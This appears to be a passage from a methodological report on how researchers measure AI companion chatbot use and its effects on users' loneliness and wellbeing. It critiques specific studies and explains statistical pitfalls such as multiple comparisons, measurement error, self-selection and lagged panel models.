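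Chandra and colleagues also used a separate dependence scale, which covers over-reliance and loss of control, among other things. Scores rose by about 9% in both groups. Attachment and dependence are therefore different outcomes, and using the words interchangeably in a report could support either an alarming or a reassuring conclusion.

Dependence scales are most useful for comparing people who all use a chatbot, such as users of two versions of the same product. To compare users with non-users, researchers need questions that anyone can answer. They could ask how often someone lost sleep, missed work or cancelled plans because of something they did on a screen. If companion users start to report these problems more often than the comparison group, the question itself did not guarantee the difference.

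### Presenting a trade-off

Combining outcomes into one score, as Luettgau and colleagues did, reduces noise and the number of tests, but it can hide changes in opposite directions. Kirk and colleagues kept two scores, one for emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and one for social health (loneliness and connection). Separate scores would show whether a companion improves users' mood while weakening their friendships. They could still miss the pattern Fang and colleagues saw, in which loneliness and socialising both fell.

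A 2026 study in *Psychology & Marketing* by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria examines this kind of trade-off. *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 167 students imagined feeling lonely and read about a chatbot that was either highly empathetic or fairly generic. Those who read about the empathetic one expected better psychological wellbeing, such as happiness and purpose, but worse social wellbeing, meaning their connection with friends, family and community. Feeling close to the chatbot appeared to account for both effects. In the second experiment, with 350 students, both effects were larger when people imagined the chatbot sitting in their room through augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the physical world.

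The headline goes well beyond the results. The students rated what they expected to happen after an imagined conversation, and none of them lost a friend in the experiments. The results show what young people believe about empathetic chatbots compared with generic ones, and those beliefs may be right.

Suppose a trial with real use found the same pattern: psychological wellbeing up by 0.30 SD and social wellbeing down by 0.20 SD. An index that averages the two would report a benefit of 0.05 SD, which most readers would take to mean that nothing much happened. The researchers should instead report both effects side by side, in the same units and with their confidence intervals. If someone needs a single number, the researchers can show how it depends on the weights. With a weight *w* on psychological wellbeing and 1 − *w* on social wellbeing, the overall effect is

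0.30*w* − 0.20(1 − *w*)

This equals zero when *w* is 0.4, so the companion is beneficial overall if psychological wellbeing gets more than 40% of the weight and harmful if it gets less. A parent and a regulator may reasonably disagree about that weight, but whoever designs a fixed index would choose it for them without their knowledge.

Averages also don't show whether the same people gain and lose. Most users might become happier and slightly more withdrawn, or some users might become happier while others lose friends. Researchers can look for these patterns by comparing how many people in each study group improved on both outcomes, worsened on both, or improved on one and worsened on the other. They should also follow people for longer, because losing friends this year may lower psychological wellbeing next year.

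### Expectations, behaviour and language

Expectations can affect any trial in which people report their own wellbeing, not just trials with waiting lists. Luettgau and colleagues note that some participants may have reported both following the advice and feeling better because they thought the researchers expected it.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* had its control group give up AI for one day, so that both groups would experience giving something up. This was meant to limit the effect of expectations, but they may still have influenced some answers. Two weeks after the experiment, people who had given up AI for two weeks reported using it much less than the control group did (by 0.43 SD), but their ChatGPT records showed no detectable difference. Only about half the participants shared these records, so a real drop could have gone unnoticed. The mismatch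 would also appear if people reported the habits they thought they should have.

Researchers can ask participants before the trial what they expect, then check whether those expectations predict the results. They can also include a question about something a companion couldn't plausibly change, such as satisfaction with local buses. If companion users report being happier with the buses too, they are probably just giving more cheerful answers.

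Participants' expectations are less likely to bias behavioural measures. The deactivation researchers asked participants each day how many people they had interacted with. The answers are still self-reported, but they are harder to bias than answers to "Do you feel isolated?" People who had given up AI reported more interactions, and the gap widened over the fortnight. Other researchers use phone records or sleep trackers, or offer a choice that requires people to give something up, as Kirk and colleagues did when they let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. However, behavioural measures need interpretation. Seeing fewer people is bad for most of us, but not for someone who has stopped meeting a friend who belittles them.

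Users' chats are another source of evidence about their wellbeing. Language models can label thousands of chats for signs of distress or disclosure, as Fang and colleagues did with GPT-4o, without relying on people to remember how they felt. But the labels are rough. When Luettgau and colleagues had a model rate the severity of each participant's problem from the transcript, its ratings correlated at only 0.35 with the participants' own. People also use companions to talk about what is going wrong, so a month of sad chats may come from someone whose life is otherwise fine. This method also can't measure the wellbeing of non-users, because they have no chats to analyse.

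Public posts are also unrepresentative, since people with nothing dramatic to report rarely post. Before their experiments, Gupta, Saxena and Kataria read comments about Replika on Reddit, YouTube and Trustpilot. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, quotes one user whose stress had almost vanished and another who had hardly any time left for friends. Researchers can use posts like these to decide which outcomes to measure, but not to estimate how common those outcomes are.

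### Fixing the outcomes in advance

Wellbeing can reasonably be measured in many ways, so a researcher can usually find an outcome that supports a preferred conclusion. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed survey data from 467 people who used AI socially. Those with deeper bonds scored much higher on relatedness, the care, closeness and belonging a relationship provides, but their loneliness differed only slightly. A researcher could use these data to argue either that companions meet social needs or that they barely affect loneliness. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, also found different results with two measures of loneliness and connection.

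Testing many outcomes also makes it more likely that at least one will appear to change by chance. A *p-value* is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true effect were zero, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If a companion has no effect and a researcher tests ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the researcher then reports only that outcome, a chance difference will look like an effect of the companion.

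Researchers should name one primary outcome before collecting data and record it in a dated public registry. They should choose it based on the decision the study is meant to inform. For a study of whether nightly use makes adults lonelier, the UCLA-8 loneliness scale is a sensible choice. They should then add a fixed set of perhaps five secondary outcomes, including at least one that could reveal a harm even if the primary outcome improves. They should also register how they will score each scale and whether respondents should count AI as company.

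Researchers should take the first measurement before assigning anyone to a group. The PHQ-4 and WHO-5 ask about the past two weeks, so using them one week into a trial would partly measure how participants felt before it began. It might be better to measure outcomes after 4 and 12 weeks, at a time of day when participants haven't just finished a chat, and again a month after the trial ends.

The primary outcome needs no correction, because there is only one. The secondary outcomes do. Suppose a trial produces these five p-values:

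| Secondary outcome | Uncorrected | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| General wellbeing (WHO-5) | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Time with other people | 0.018 | 0.072 | 0.045 |
| Depression and anxiety (PHQ-4) | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.045 |
| Social connection (Lubben-6) | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.056 |
| Sleep | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Both corrections start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. The Holm method multiplies the smallest by 5, the next by 4, and so on down to 1. Any corrected value lower than the one above it in the table is raised to match. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%.

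The Benjamini–Hochberg method multiplies each p-value by 5 and divides it by its rank. Time with other people ranks second, so its corrected value is 0.018 × 5 ÷ 2 = 0.045. If a corrected value is higher than the next-ranked result's, the method lowers it to match. This method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the results that researchers call significant.

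Without correction, four of the five outcomes look significant. Three remain significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and only general wellbeing does after Holm. Holm is better suited to cases where one false positive could do real damage, such as when a regulator will act on any statistically significant harm. Benjamini–Hochberg suits secondary outcomes that mainly suggest what to study next. Researchers should choose between them in advance and also publish the uncorrected p-values so readers can apply their own standard.

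The choice of which tests to correct for multiple comparisons can also change a conclusion. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, the researchers registered loneliness and emotional state as two separate hypotheses and corrected neither. Loneliness fell (p = 0.028), and emotional state did not detectably change. Applying the Holm correction to those two tests would have raised the p-value for loneliness to 0.056. The researchers followed their plan, and loneliness was still lower two weeks later (corrected p = 0.047). But the first loneliness result is significant only if it is not corrected for the other test, so calling it "significant" overstates the evidence.

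## Measuring how much and how people use a companion

To relate wellbeing to companion use, researchers also need to measure the use itself, which they call the *dose*. Research on teenagers and screens relied for years on the obvious measure, the number of hours a day people said they spent. These "screen time" totals combined activities that have little in common, and they depended on people's memory.

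### What went wrong with screen time

In *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski tried to rely less on memory by using time-use diaries. They analysed data from 17,247 adolescents in Ireland, the US and the UK who had filled in diaries for one or two days and had also estimated their usual screen use. The two measures were only weakly correlated. In *Improving Measurement*, the version of the study in her thesis, Orben reports correlations of 0.18 in Ireland and the UK and below 0.1 in the US.

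The choice of measure also changed the apparent harm. In Ireland, adolescents who estimated one standard deviation (SD) more screen use had wellbeing about 0.15 SD lower, but the difference was only 0.06 or 0.07 SD when screen use was measured with diaries. In the UK, the difference was 0.08 SD with estimates, 0.04 SD with weekday diaries and zero with weekend diaries. The US data showed no clear association with either estimates or total diary time.

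Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) objected in a commentary that the estimates and the diaries covered different lists of activities, so they were unlikely to agree. When Twenge and colleagues compared only weekday gaming in the Irish data, the correlation rose to 0.33. A one-day diary is also a noisy measure of someone's usual habits, so faulty memory explains only part of the disagreement.

Their other main objection was that the diary totals still combined television, phone calls, games and social media. If only one of these is associated with low wellbeing, including the others dilutes the association. Chang (2025), in *Types of Adolescent Screen Use and Positive Wellbeing*, split the screen use in British diaries into four activities. Social screen time and browsing were associated with lower happiness in several areas of life, while the associations for games and videos were weaker.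 A measure of "time with AI" has the same problem, because it counts an hour spent on spreadsheet formulas together with an hour spent talking about a break-up.

### Memory against logs

Logs provide a stricter test of memory because a phone or company records use as it happens. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled 66 comparisons from 44 studies of phones, social media and other digital media. Self-reported and logged use had a pooled correlation of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42). In a separate set of 49 comparisons, the average self-report came within 5% of the logged average only three times. Of the rest, 23 were too high and 23 too low, so no standard correction would make self-reports accurate. Scores on questionnaires about "problematic" use correlated with logged use at only 0.25, so they are a poor substitute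 for measuring time.

Newer estimates of how closely self-reported use matches logged use vary widely. Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026), in *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, asked 103 TikTok users how often they had used the app in the past month and compared the answers with each person's TikTok data file. The correlations ran from 0.47 to 0.65, depending on what the researchers counted in the files. But of two people who answered "sometimes", one had received 99 videos and the other 19,526. Other recent studies reviewed in the paper found correlations between 0.04 and 0.58.

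One of those studies had people rate their use of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube every day. Each person's ratings rose and fell closely with their own logged time, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.95. People seem to know when they have used an app more than usual that day, even if they can't say how their monthly use compares with someone else's. Daily questions are therefore a reasonable fallback when researchers want to study within-person change but can't get logs.

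People also misjudge what they use chatbots for. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) had 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude rank the roles they gave the AI in personal matters, such as making a decision for them or helping them weigh one up. An AI model then labelled 140,834 of their past messages. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common role. As a group, they ranked "decision-maker" third, but it was the most common role in their messages. Some of the mismatch may be because the model applied the role labels differently than participants did, but 92% of participants agreed that the labelled results reflected their use.

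### How errors change the result

Suppose the true correlation between companion use and wellbeing is −0.20, and self-reports correlate with true use at 0.38. If the errors are random, a survey will find roughly

−0.20 × 0.38 ≈ −0.08

This calculation assumes that the logs are accurate and that the wellbeing scale has no error of its own, which would shrink the correlation further. A study needs about 190 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.20, but about 1,360 to detect one of −0.08. Random error can therefore make a real association look trivial or cause a study to miss it.

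Errors that depend on mood are worse, because they can push the result either way. Someone who feels low may remember their evenings as having disappeared into the phone. Someone ashamed of nightly romantic chats may leave them out. To include this, add a term *c* for the part of the reporting error that goes with wellbeing:

survey correlation = 0.38 × true correlation + *c*

| True correlation | Who misreports | *c* | Survey correlation |
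|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | Errors are random | 0 | −0.08 |
| −0.20 | People with low wellbeing overestimate | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| −0.20 | People with low wellbeing underestimate | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0 | People with low wellbeing overestimate | −0.10 | −0.10 |

A *c* of 0.10 requires only a weak correlation, about 0.11, between error and wellbeing. Some researchers divide a survey correlation by 0.38 to undo the shrinkage. That works in the first row, but in the last row it would turn a false correlation of −0.10 into a false one of −0.26.

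There is some evidence that people who feel bad overestimate their use. *Real-world adolescent smartphone use is associated with improvements in mood* cites research in which people with lower wellbeing overestimated their phone and social media use. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared phone tracking with self-reports from 495 adolescents. The use they recalled over the past year correlated slightly with symptoms such as anxiety and low mood, but tracked social media use did not. Mood-related error would produce this pattern, although the coefficient was only 0.05 and the two measures covered different periods. Both measures had about the same small association with behaviour problems, so better measurement doesn't remove every association. With companions, embarrassment might instead lead people who feel bad to underreport their use.

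### The dimensions of dose

| Dimension | How researchers can measure it | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Company, browser or phone logs; daily self-reports | Whether the person was paying attention, or had left the app open |
| Messages | Counts from logs or donated chats | Length and content |
| Sessions | Logs, split wherever the user pauses for a set time | The count changes with the pause chosen |
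| Days used | Logs or a daily question | A single "good night" counts as a full day |
| Length of relationship | Account records, or asking when it began | Switches between apps or characters |
| Purpose | A multiple-choice question, the user's own description, or labels on chats | Most people have several purposes |
| Self-disclosure | A questionnaire on willingness to share, or labels on messages | In role-play, the secret may belong to a character |
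| How strongly the model seeks a relationship | Ratings of its replies, or a setting that researchers control | Updates and users' own instructions change it |

Even simple measures, such as the number of sessions, need a definition. Griffiths and colleagues started a new TikTok session after any gap of five minutes, and found similar results with gaps of 10 or 15 minutes. The Stanford study of Character.AI defined a session as a conversation that began with the chatbot's greeting, and the donated sessions averaged about 100 messages. Because these definitions differ, the numbers of sessions in the two studies aren't comparable.

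Relationship-seeking is a property of the product, so experimenters can randomly assign people to different levels of it, as Kirk and colleagues did. It can also change the other dimensions. Cheng and colleagues analysed 95,000 prompts from a three-week trial and found that people assigned to a flattering model asked it for judgments and decisions more often. The model's behaviour therefore partly determines what people use it for, even though a survey would record this as the user's choice.

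### Text minutes and voice minutes

In the four-week ChatGPT trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with a neutral voice and 6.16 with an engaging one. The engaging voice group therefore spent 42% more time with the chatbot than the text group, but minutes of voice and text are hard to compare. People speak several times faster than most of them type on a phone, so they can say much more in a minute of voice. A minute of text may include waiting, rereading and looking at something else. Voice also carries tone, and is hard to use with other people in the room.

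Researchers should therefore analyse text and voice use separately, and count the user's words and the model's words as well as the minutes. They may also have to recruit voice users deliberately. In the survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 87% of regular users mostly got text replies, 12% used text and voice about equally, and 1% mainly used voice. Where a survey appears can exclude more voice users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked survey answers to OpenAI's usage records, but the survey appeared only on the website, while the advanced voice mode was at first available only on mobile devices.

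### Intensity and companionship on Character.AI

The Character.AI survey introduced at the start shows how much depends on the definition of use. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 US adults who had used the service for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Of these, 237 donated chats containing 464,687 messages. (Stanford HAI gives 244 donors, the figure from an earlier version.) The wellbeing score averaged answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

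Zhang and colleagues defined companionship use in three ways: the main purpose people chose from a list, the words they used to describe their relationship with the chatbot, and the share of their donated sessions that an AI model classed as companionship. They estimated how wellbeing related to companionship and to overall intensity of use, adjusting for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the service.

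| Definition of companionship use | Companionship and wellbeing | Intensity and wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Stated main purpose | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) | +0.27 (0.19 to 0.35) |
| Own description of the relationship | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.17) | +0.29 (0.21 to 0.37) |
| Share of donated sessions | −0.27 (−0.46 to −0.09) | −0.08 (−0.27 to 0.12) |

*Coefficients with 95% confidence intervals.*

In the full sample, more intense users reported higher wellbeing and companionship users reported lower wellbeing. A study that measured only one of these could have linked companion use to either higher or lower wellbeing, depending on which it measured. The paper calls the coefficients standardised, but the models' intercepts, mostly around 4.6, suggest that wellbeing stayed in its original scale points and that the coefficients are therefore not in SD units. Their sizes also aren't directly comparable,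 because the first two definitions divide people into two groups while the third is a continuous measure.

"Intensity" is also a misleading name for what the questionnaire measured. Only one of its seven items, listed in the supplement to the 2026 journal version, is about time spent. Another is about how many chatbots people feel able to confide in. The other five measure agreement with statements such as being proud to say they use the chatbots, or being sorry to lose them. Cheerful people may agree with such statements more readily, which could produce a positive association with wellbeing even if time spent had none. Zhang and colleagues found the same results when they separated behaviour from attitudes, but their behaviour score still included the question about confiding. They used the donated chats to measure purpose, and measured intensity only with the questionnaire.

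They also tested whether the link between companionship and wellbeing grew with intensity of use. When they defined companionship users by stated purpose, the link became more negative by 0.31 for each unit of intensity. Wellbeing rose by 0.30 per unit among other users, but stayed flat among companionship users (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01), give or take about a quarter of a point. The gap widened because other users' wellbeing was higher at high intensity, so the model doesn't support the conclusion that heavy companionship users fare worse than light ones. The other two definitions showed no clear interaction.

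The results for self-disclosure were more worrying. Among the 12% of users who named companionship as their main purpose, each extra unit of willingness to confide was associated with wellbeing about 0.30 points lower, while among other users it was associated with slightly higher wellbeing. Again, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant when Zhang and colleagues used people's own descriptions to define companionship.

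In the published model, intense use had a more positive association with wellbeing among people with small social networks (about 0.36 per unit of intensity for someone whose network was one standard deviation below average, against 0.14 for someone one standard deviation above). Stanford HAI describes intense use among people with small networks as correlated with poor wellbeing. These users did report lower wellbeing than people with many friends, but they were doing better than equally isolated light users.

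These coefficients are associations, not effects, though the team's 12-month follow-up gives some evidence about the direction of influence. The donated chats are also limited because participants chose which conversations to share. Among otherwise similar people, donors had lower wellbeing, used chatbots less intensely and disclosed more than non-donors. (The supplement's text instead describes donors' use as more intense.) Zhang and colleagues statistically corrected for who donated, but they predicted donation from length of use, age, gender and relationship status, leaving out wellbeing and intensity.

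The negative association with companionship is the best-supported result because it appeared under all three definitions. Asking about purpose in several ways takes little effort, and other researchers should do the same.

### Curves and very heavy users

The relation between how much people use a companion and their wellbeing may not be linear. Researchers on both sides of the screen-time dispute found nonlinear relations. Twenge and Campbell (2018), in *Associations between screen time and lower psychological well-being among children and adolescents*, studied 40,337 US children and found that more screen time was associated with lower wellbeing only beyond one hour a day. Przybylski and Weinstein studied 120,115 British 15-year-olds and, according to the review *Positive Effects of Digital Technology Use by Adolescents*, found that moderate use was associated with higher wellbeing, up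 to about 1 hour 40 minutes of video games or 1 hour 57 minutes of smartphone use on a weekday.

Fitting a straight line can miss such a pattern completely. Imagine three groups of equal size who use a companion for 0, 20 and 40 minutes a day and have average wellbeing scores of 60, 64 and 60. The correlation between minutes and wellbeing is zero. Researchers should plot average wellbeing at each level of use and say in advance which curve they will fit. They shouldn't assume that companions follow the screen-time curve, because teenagers who never look at a screen are unusual, perhaps in ways that affect wellbeing, whereas most people don't use a companion.

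A few very heavy users can determine the slope of a straight line fitted to the data. In the ChatGPT trial, average use was 5.32 minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged 27.65 and the lightest 1.01. A person's influence on the slope grows with the square of their distance from the average, so the heaviest user counted about 27 times as much as the lightest. Converting minutes to a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling of use counts as one step, reduces this influence. Researchers should also report the result with and without the heaviest users.

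Leaving out daily users would be a mistake, since they may be at most risk, but ordinary surveys contain very few of them. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, 20.2% of respondents had ever used an AI companion. Of those, 31.1% had done so only once or twice and 7.6% used one daily. At these rates, a survey of 1,000 people would include about 63 who had used a companion only once or twice and 15 who used one daily. To learn about daily use, researchers have to recruit daily users on purpose.

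### When the product changes

Nadia may spend 40 minutes with her companion every evening in May and June, even if the company makes the model less affectionate on 1 June. Her usage time would stay the same although the companion had changed. Zhang and colleagues' donated chats and survey data span November 2022 to January 2025. As outsiders, they could not tell whether Character.AI had changed its moderation or design in that time, or how any change had affected the chatbots.

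Users' habits change too. Cheng and colleagues found that the number of messages each person sent roughly doubled every year, and that the odds that a personal question was a request for a verdict, a decision or a script rose by 35–40% a year. Their data can't separate the effect of new models from the effect of users' growing familiarity with AI.

Researchers who study a live product should record the date of each session and, where possible, the model version. They can also send the product the same set of test messages every week and have raters score how warm the replies are and how strongly they encourage the user to keep talking. A sudden jump in the scores would reveal an update that the company hadn't announced. Comparing people only with others surveyed in the same weeks also helps, provided everyone received the update at once.

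In a trial, researchers can often fix the model version for the whole study. This keeps the treatment constant, but the version may be off the market before the results appear. Researchers should publish the test messages and scores with the results, so that readers can judge how closely a newer companion resembles the one in the trial.

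## Dealing with self-selection when use is not assigned

Even a perfect log of Nadia's conversations would not show why she started them. She installed her companion after a break-up, and many other people probably start using one when they are already lonely. Trials that assign people to use a companion rarely last more than a few weeks, so most evidence about longer periods comes from people who chose for themselves whether to use one. Researchers can reduce the influence of that choice on their results in several ways, but each depends on an assumption they can't fully check.

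### How lonely people's choices can look like harm

Suppose researchers measure people's loneliness in January, their companion use over the following months, and their loneliness again a year later. The companion has no effect on anyone. Lonelier people use it more, so January loneliness has a correlation of 0.3 with use. Loneliness also tends to last, so January loneliness has a correlation of 0.8 with loneliness a year later. If nothing else connects use with later loneliness, the correlation between them is

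0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

Heavier users end the year lonelier, although the companion did nothing to them.

The obvious remedy is to adjust for January loneliness, by comparing people who were equally lonely at the start. With a perfect measure of loneliness, the association would disappear. But questionnaires contain error. The *reliability* of a scale is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. If the January scale has a reliability of 0.7, correlations with its scores are smaller than correlations with true loneliness by a factor of √0.7, or about 0.84:

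- January score and use: 0.3 × 0.84 ≈ 0.25
- January score and later loneliness: 0.8 × 0.84 ≈ 0.67

After adjustment for the January score, the coefficient for use is

(0.24 − 0.25 × 0.67) ÷ (1 − 0.25²) ≈ 0.08

The numerator subtracts the part of the correlation that the January score accounts for, and the denominator adjusts for the overlap between the score and use. People who use the companion one SD more still appear to end the year 0.08 SD lonelier, because people with the same score aren't always equally lonely, and those who use the companion more are lonelier on average.

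| Reliability of the January scale | False coefficient after adjustment |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 |

A larger sample doesn't remove the false effect. With 1,000 people and a reliability of 0.7, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.12, so it would be statistically significant.

Published estimates are often about this size. In the 12-month follow-up of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, people whose use was one SD more intense at the second survey had wellbeing 0.08 SD lower, after adjustment for their wellbeing a year earlier. A coefficient of this size is weak evidence of an effect, though the estimate may still be right. The study's wellbeing scale had an internal consistency of 0.88, and a reliability that high would leave a false coefficient of only about 0.03 in the example. (True reliability may be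 lower, because internal consistency doesn't count error from someone's mood on the day.) Imperfect adjustment could also have hidden some harm, because more intense users reported higher wellbeing in the team's earlier survey.

### Control variables

Besides January loneliness, researchers usually control for other variables, such as age, gender and relationship status. To interpret the adjusted association as an effect, they have to assume that they have measured every important confounder. *Unmasking artifactual links*, a reanalysis of research on self-esteem and relationships, points out that researchers often overlook a further assumption, that they have measured the confounders without error.

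Studies that rely on control variables also have to assume that companion use does not affect those variables. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Its model accounts for about half the variation in loneliness, using factors that include neuroticism, the size of people's social networks and problematic chatbot use. Use itself did not directly predict loneliness. But if heavy use makes some people's use problematic or shrinks their social networks, controlling for those factors hides any loneliness it causes through them, so the finding is compatible with a harmful effect.

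### Matching users with similar non-users

In matching, researchers estimate each person's *propensity score*, the probability that someone with their recorded characteristics would be a user, and compare users with non-users who have similar scores. They can then check whether the two groups look alike, and leave out users who resemble no one in the comparison group. Matching still depends on researchers having recorded every important confounder. If nobody recorded break-ups, Nadia may be matched with someone who posts as often as she does but is happily married.

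Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied this method to public Reddit posts. They compared 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" in the main Replika forum with three other groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted in general forums about films and cute animals. They matched people on how often they posted, the words they used, and how often their earlier posts showed signs of loneliness, depression and other distress.

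After matching, 1,984 Replika users remained, and the largest difference between the groups on any recorded characteristic fell from 0.42 SD to 0.23 SD. That is just under the limit of 0.25 that Yuan and colleagues used, but many researchers prefer a limit of 0.1. The remaining difference could matter when the effects under study are small.

### Difference-in-differences

Yuan and colleagues then compared how the groups changed over time. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, takes the change among users and subtracts the change among non-users over the same period. Suppose users' loneliness rises from 50 to 54 while non-users' rises from 42 to 44. The estimated effect is

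(54 − 50) − (44 − 42) = 2 points

The method removes the initial 8-point gap and the influence of anything else that stays constant, including some confounders that nobody measured. But researchers have to assume *parallel trends*, meaning that users and non-users would have changed by the same amount if nobody had used a companion.

That assumption is doubtful for companions, because people may start using one just as their lives are changing. Nadia's loneliness would have changed after her break-up with or without the app. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, an announcement of the study, reports that interviewees had often turned to companions during loneliness, grief or a break-up. Yuan and colleagues checked for parallel trends in smoothed graphs of the year before and saw no systematic divergence. Such graphs can miss a change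 in the last few weeks before someone starts.

### What the Reddit posts can and cannot show

Yuan and colleagues found that signs of loneliness and suicidal thoughts increased among Replika users relative to all three comparison groups. But the published changes for each group suggest that much of the difference came from the comparison groups:

| Posts showing signs of | Replika users | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini forums | Voice assistant forums | General forums |
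|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +3% | −43% | −47% | −30% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +12% | −19% | −10% | −17% |

*Change from the year before to the year after. The paper doesn't state the units, but the figures make sense only as proportional changes.*

Replika users' expressions of loneliness barely changed, while everyone else's fell. The companion might have kept theirs from falling too. But matching can also produce this pattern even if the companion had no effect. If Replika users are lonelier than most people year after year, their closest matches will include voice assistant users who were having an unusually lonely year. Those people will tend to return to their normal level the next year, which will make the Replika users seem to have done worse.

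The differences also look much larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. In the matched comparison, loneliness was 63% to 106% higher among Replika users than in the three comparison groups. The difference-in-differences estimates were between 0.44 and 0.58, apparently in percentage points, which would be about five extra posts in every 1,000. The two methods gave different results for some outcomes. For example, compared with voice assistant users, Replika users showed no detectable difference in depression in the matched comparison but a significant increase in the difference-in-differences analysis.

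Another problem is that Yuan and colleagues counted the "before" and "after" years from a person's first post or comment in a Replika forum, which may have come long after they started using the app. Only the "after" year can include posts in those forums, and people who begin writing about "my Replika" will use more words about relationships even if nothing else in their lives has changed. Some people may also have joined a forum because they were upset. The search covered posts from January 2023, shortly before Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play and distressed many of its users.

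The software that labelled the posts was right about 90% of the time in tests. If 1% of posts express loneliness, and the software correctly labels 90% of those posts and 90% of the rest, it will flag 0.9% of all posts correctly and 9.9% wrongly. About 11 in 12 flagged posts will therefore be mistakes. A modest change in what people write about could shift the share of posts flagged by half a percentage point.

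The public posts cover two years without relying on anyone's memory, and people didn't write them for a researcher. They can show that the language of a large group changed, and when, but not how people felt when they weren't posting, or anything about users who never post. Aalto University describes the study as one of the first "causal" long-term studies of companions, but Yuan and colleagues say that it cannot establish true causality.

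### Lagged models

When researchers survey the same people repeatedly, they can use the order of events. A *cross-lagged panel model* estimates two equations together:

- loneliness now = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier use + everything else
- use now = *c* × earlier use + *d* × earlier loneliness + everything else

If *b* is positive, people who used a companion more than others became lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict. If *d* is positive, lonelier people increased their use. Today's loneliness can't cause last year's use, so the model avoids the simplest form of reverse causation. But it still relies on controlling for earlier loneliness and use, so researchers have to assume that nothing else about people explains both their use and their later loneliness.

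Stable differences between people often break that assumption. Suppose half the variation in loneliness and half the variation in companion use comes from lasting traits, which have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. The other half consists of brief ups and downs that are unrelated and don't carry over to the next survey. Neither use nor loneliness affects the other. Loneliness will then have a correlation of 0.5 with itself a year later, and so will use. The correlation between use and loneliness will be 0.3, whether researchers measure them on the same day or a year apart. The model will estimate

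*b* = (0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.16

The calculation for *d* is identical. The survey results show only that some people are usually lonelier than others and usually use chatbots more, even though they look like evidence of a vicious circle in which loneliness and chatbot use increase each other.

### Separating within-person change from stable differences

A *random-intercept cross-lagged panel model* is meant to remove these stable differences. It estimates each person's usual level of loneliness and use, then relates departures from those levels. Suppose Nadia usually scores 50 for loneliness and talks to her companion for 30 minutes a day. Researchers can use the model to examine whether her loneliness rises above 50 after a period when she talks for 45.

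The model suits loneliness because loneliness is partly a lasting trait. *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?*, a study of loneliness and conspiracy beliefs, gives this as a reason for using it.

Two surveys aren't enough to separate people's fixed levels of loneliness from loneliness that carries over from one survey to the next. Suppose loneliness has a correlation of 0.8 between the first survey and the second. Fixed levels plus some noise could explain this, but so could strong carry-over with no fixed levels. A third survey can distinguish the two, because the correlation between the first and third would still be 0.8 under fixed levels but would fall to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 under carry-over. A model of loneliness and use that includes both fixed levels and carry-over has 13 unknowns with two surveys, which provide only 10 variances and covariances. With three surveys, it has 20 unknowns and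 21 variances and covariances.

Three surveys are therefore the minimum. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year*, which reviews the dispute over these models, adds that small studies with fewer than four surveys can give unstable results. It also cites work suggesting that some of the "stable differences" estimated with these models may not be real.

Researchers who use the within-person model must still assume that nothing else that changes over time, such as a break-up, affects both use and loneliness. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression*, a critique of lagged models, argues that the random-intercept version can therefore produce false effects much as the older version does. The model can also miss real effects. If Nadia's companion made her permanently lonelier before the first survey, the model would count the increase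 as part of her usual level.

### What happened with screen time

Screen-time researchers faced this problem first. In *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019) used a large representative survey that followed adolescents over time to separate differences between adolescents from changes within each one. They found that social media use was not a strong predictor of life satisfaction. The effects were "small at best", ran in both directions between use and satisfaction, differed between girls and boys, and depended on the method of analysis.

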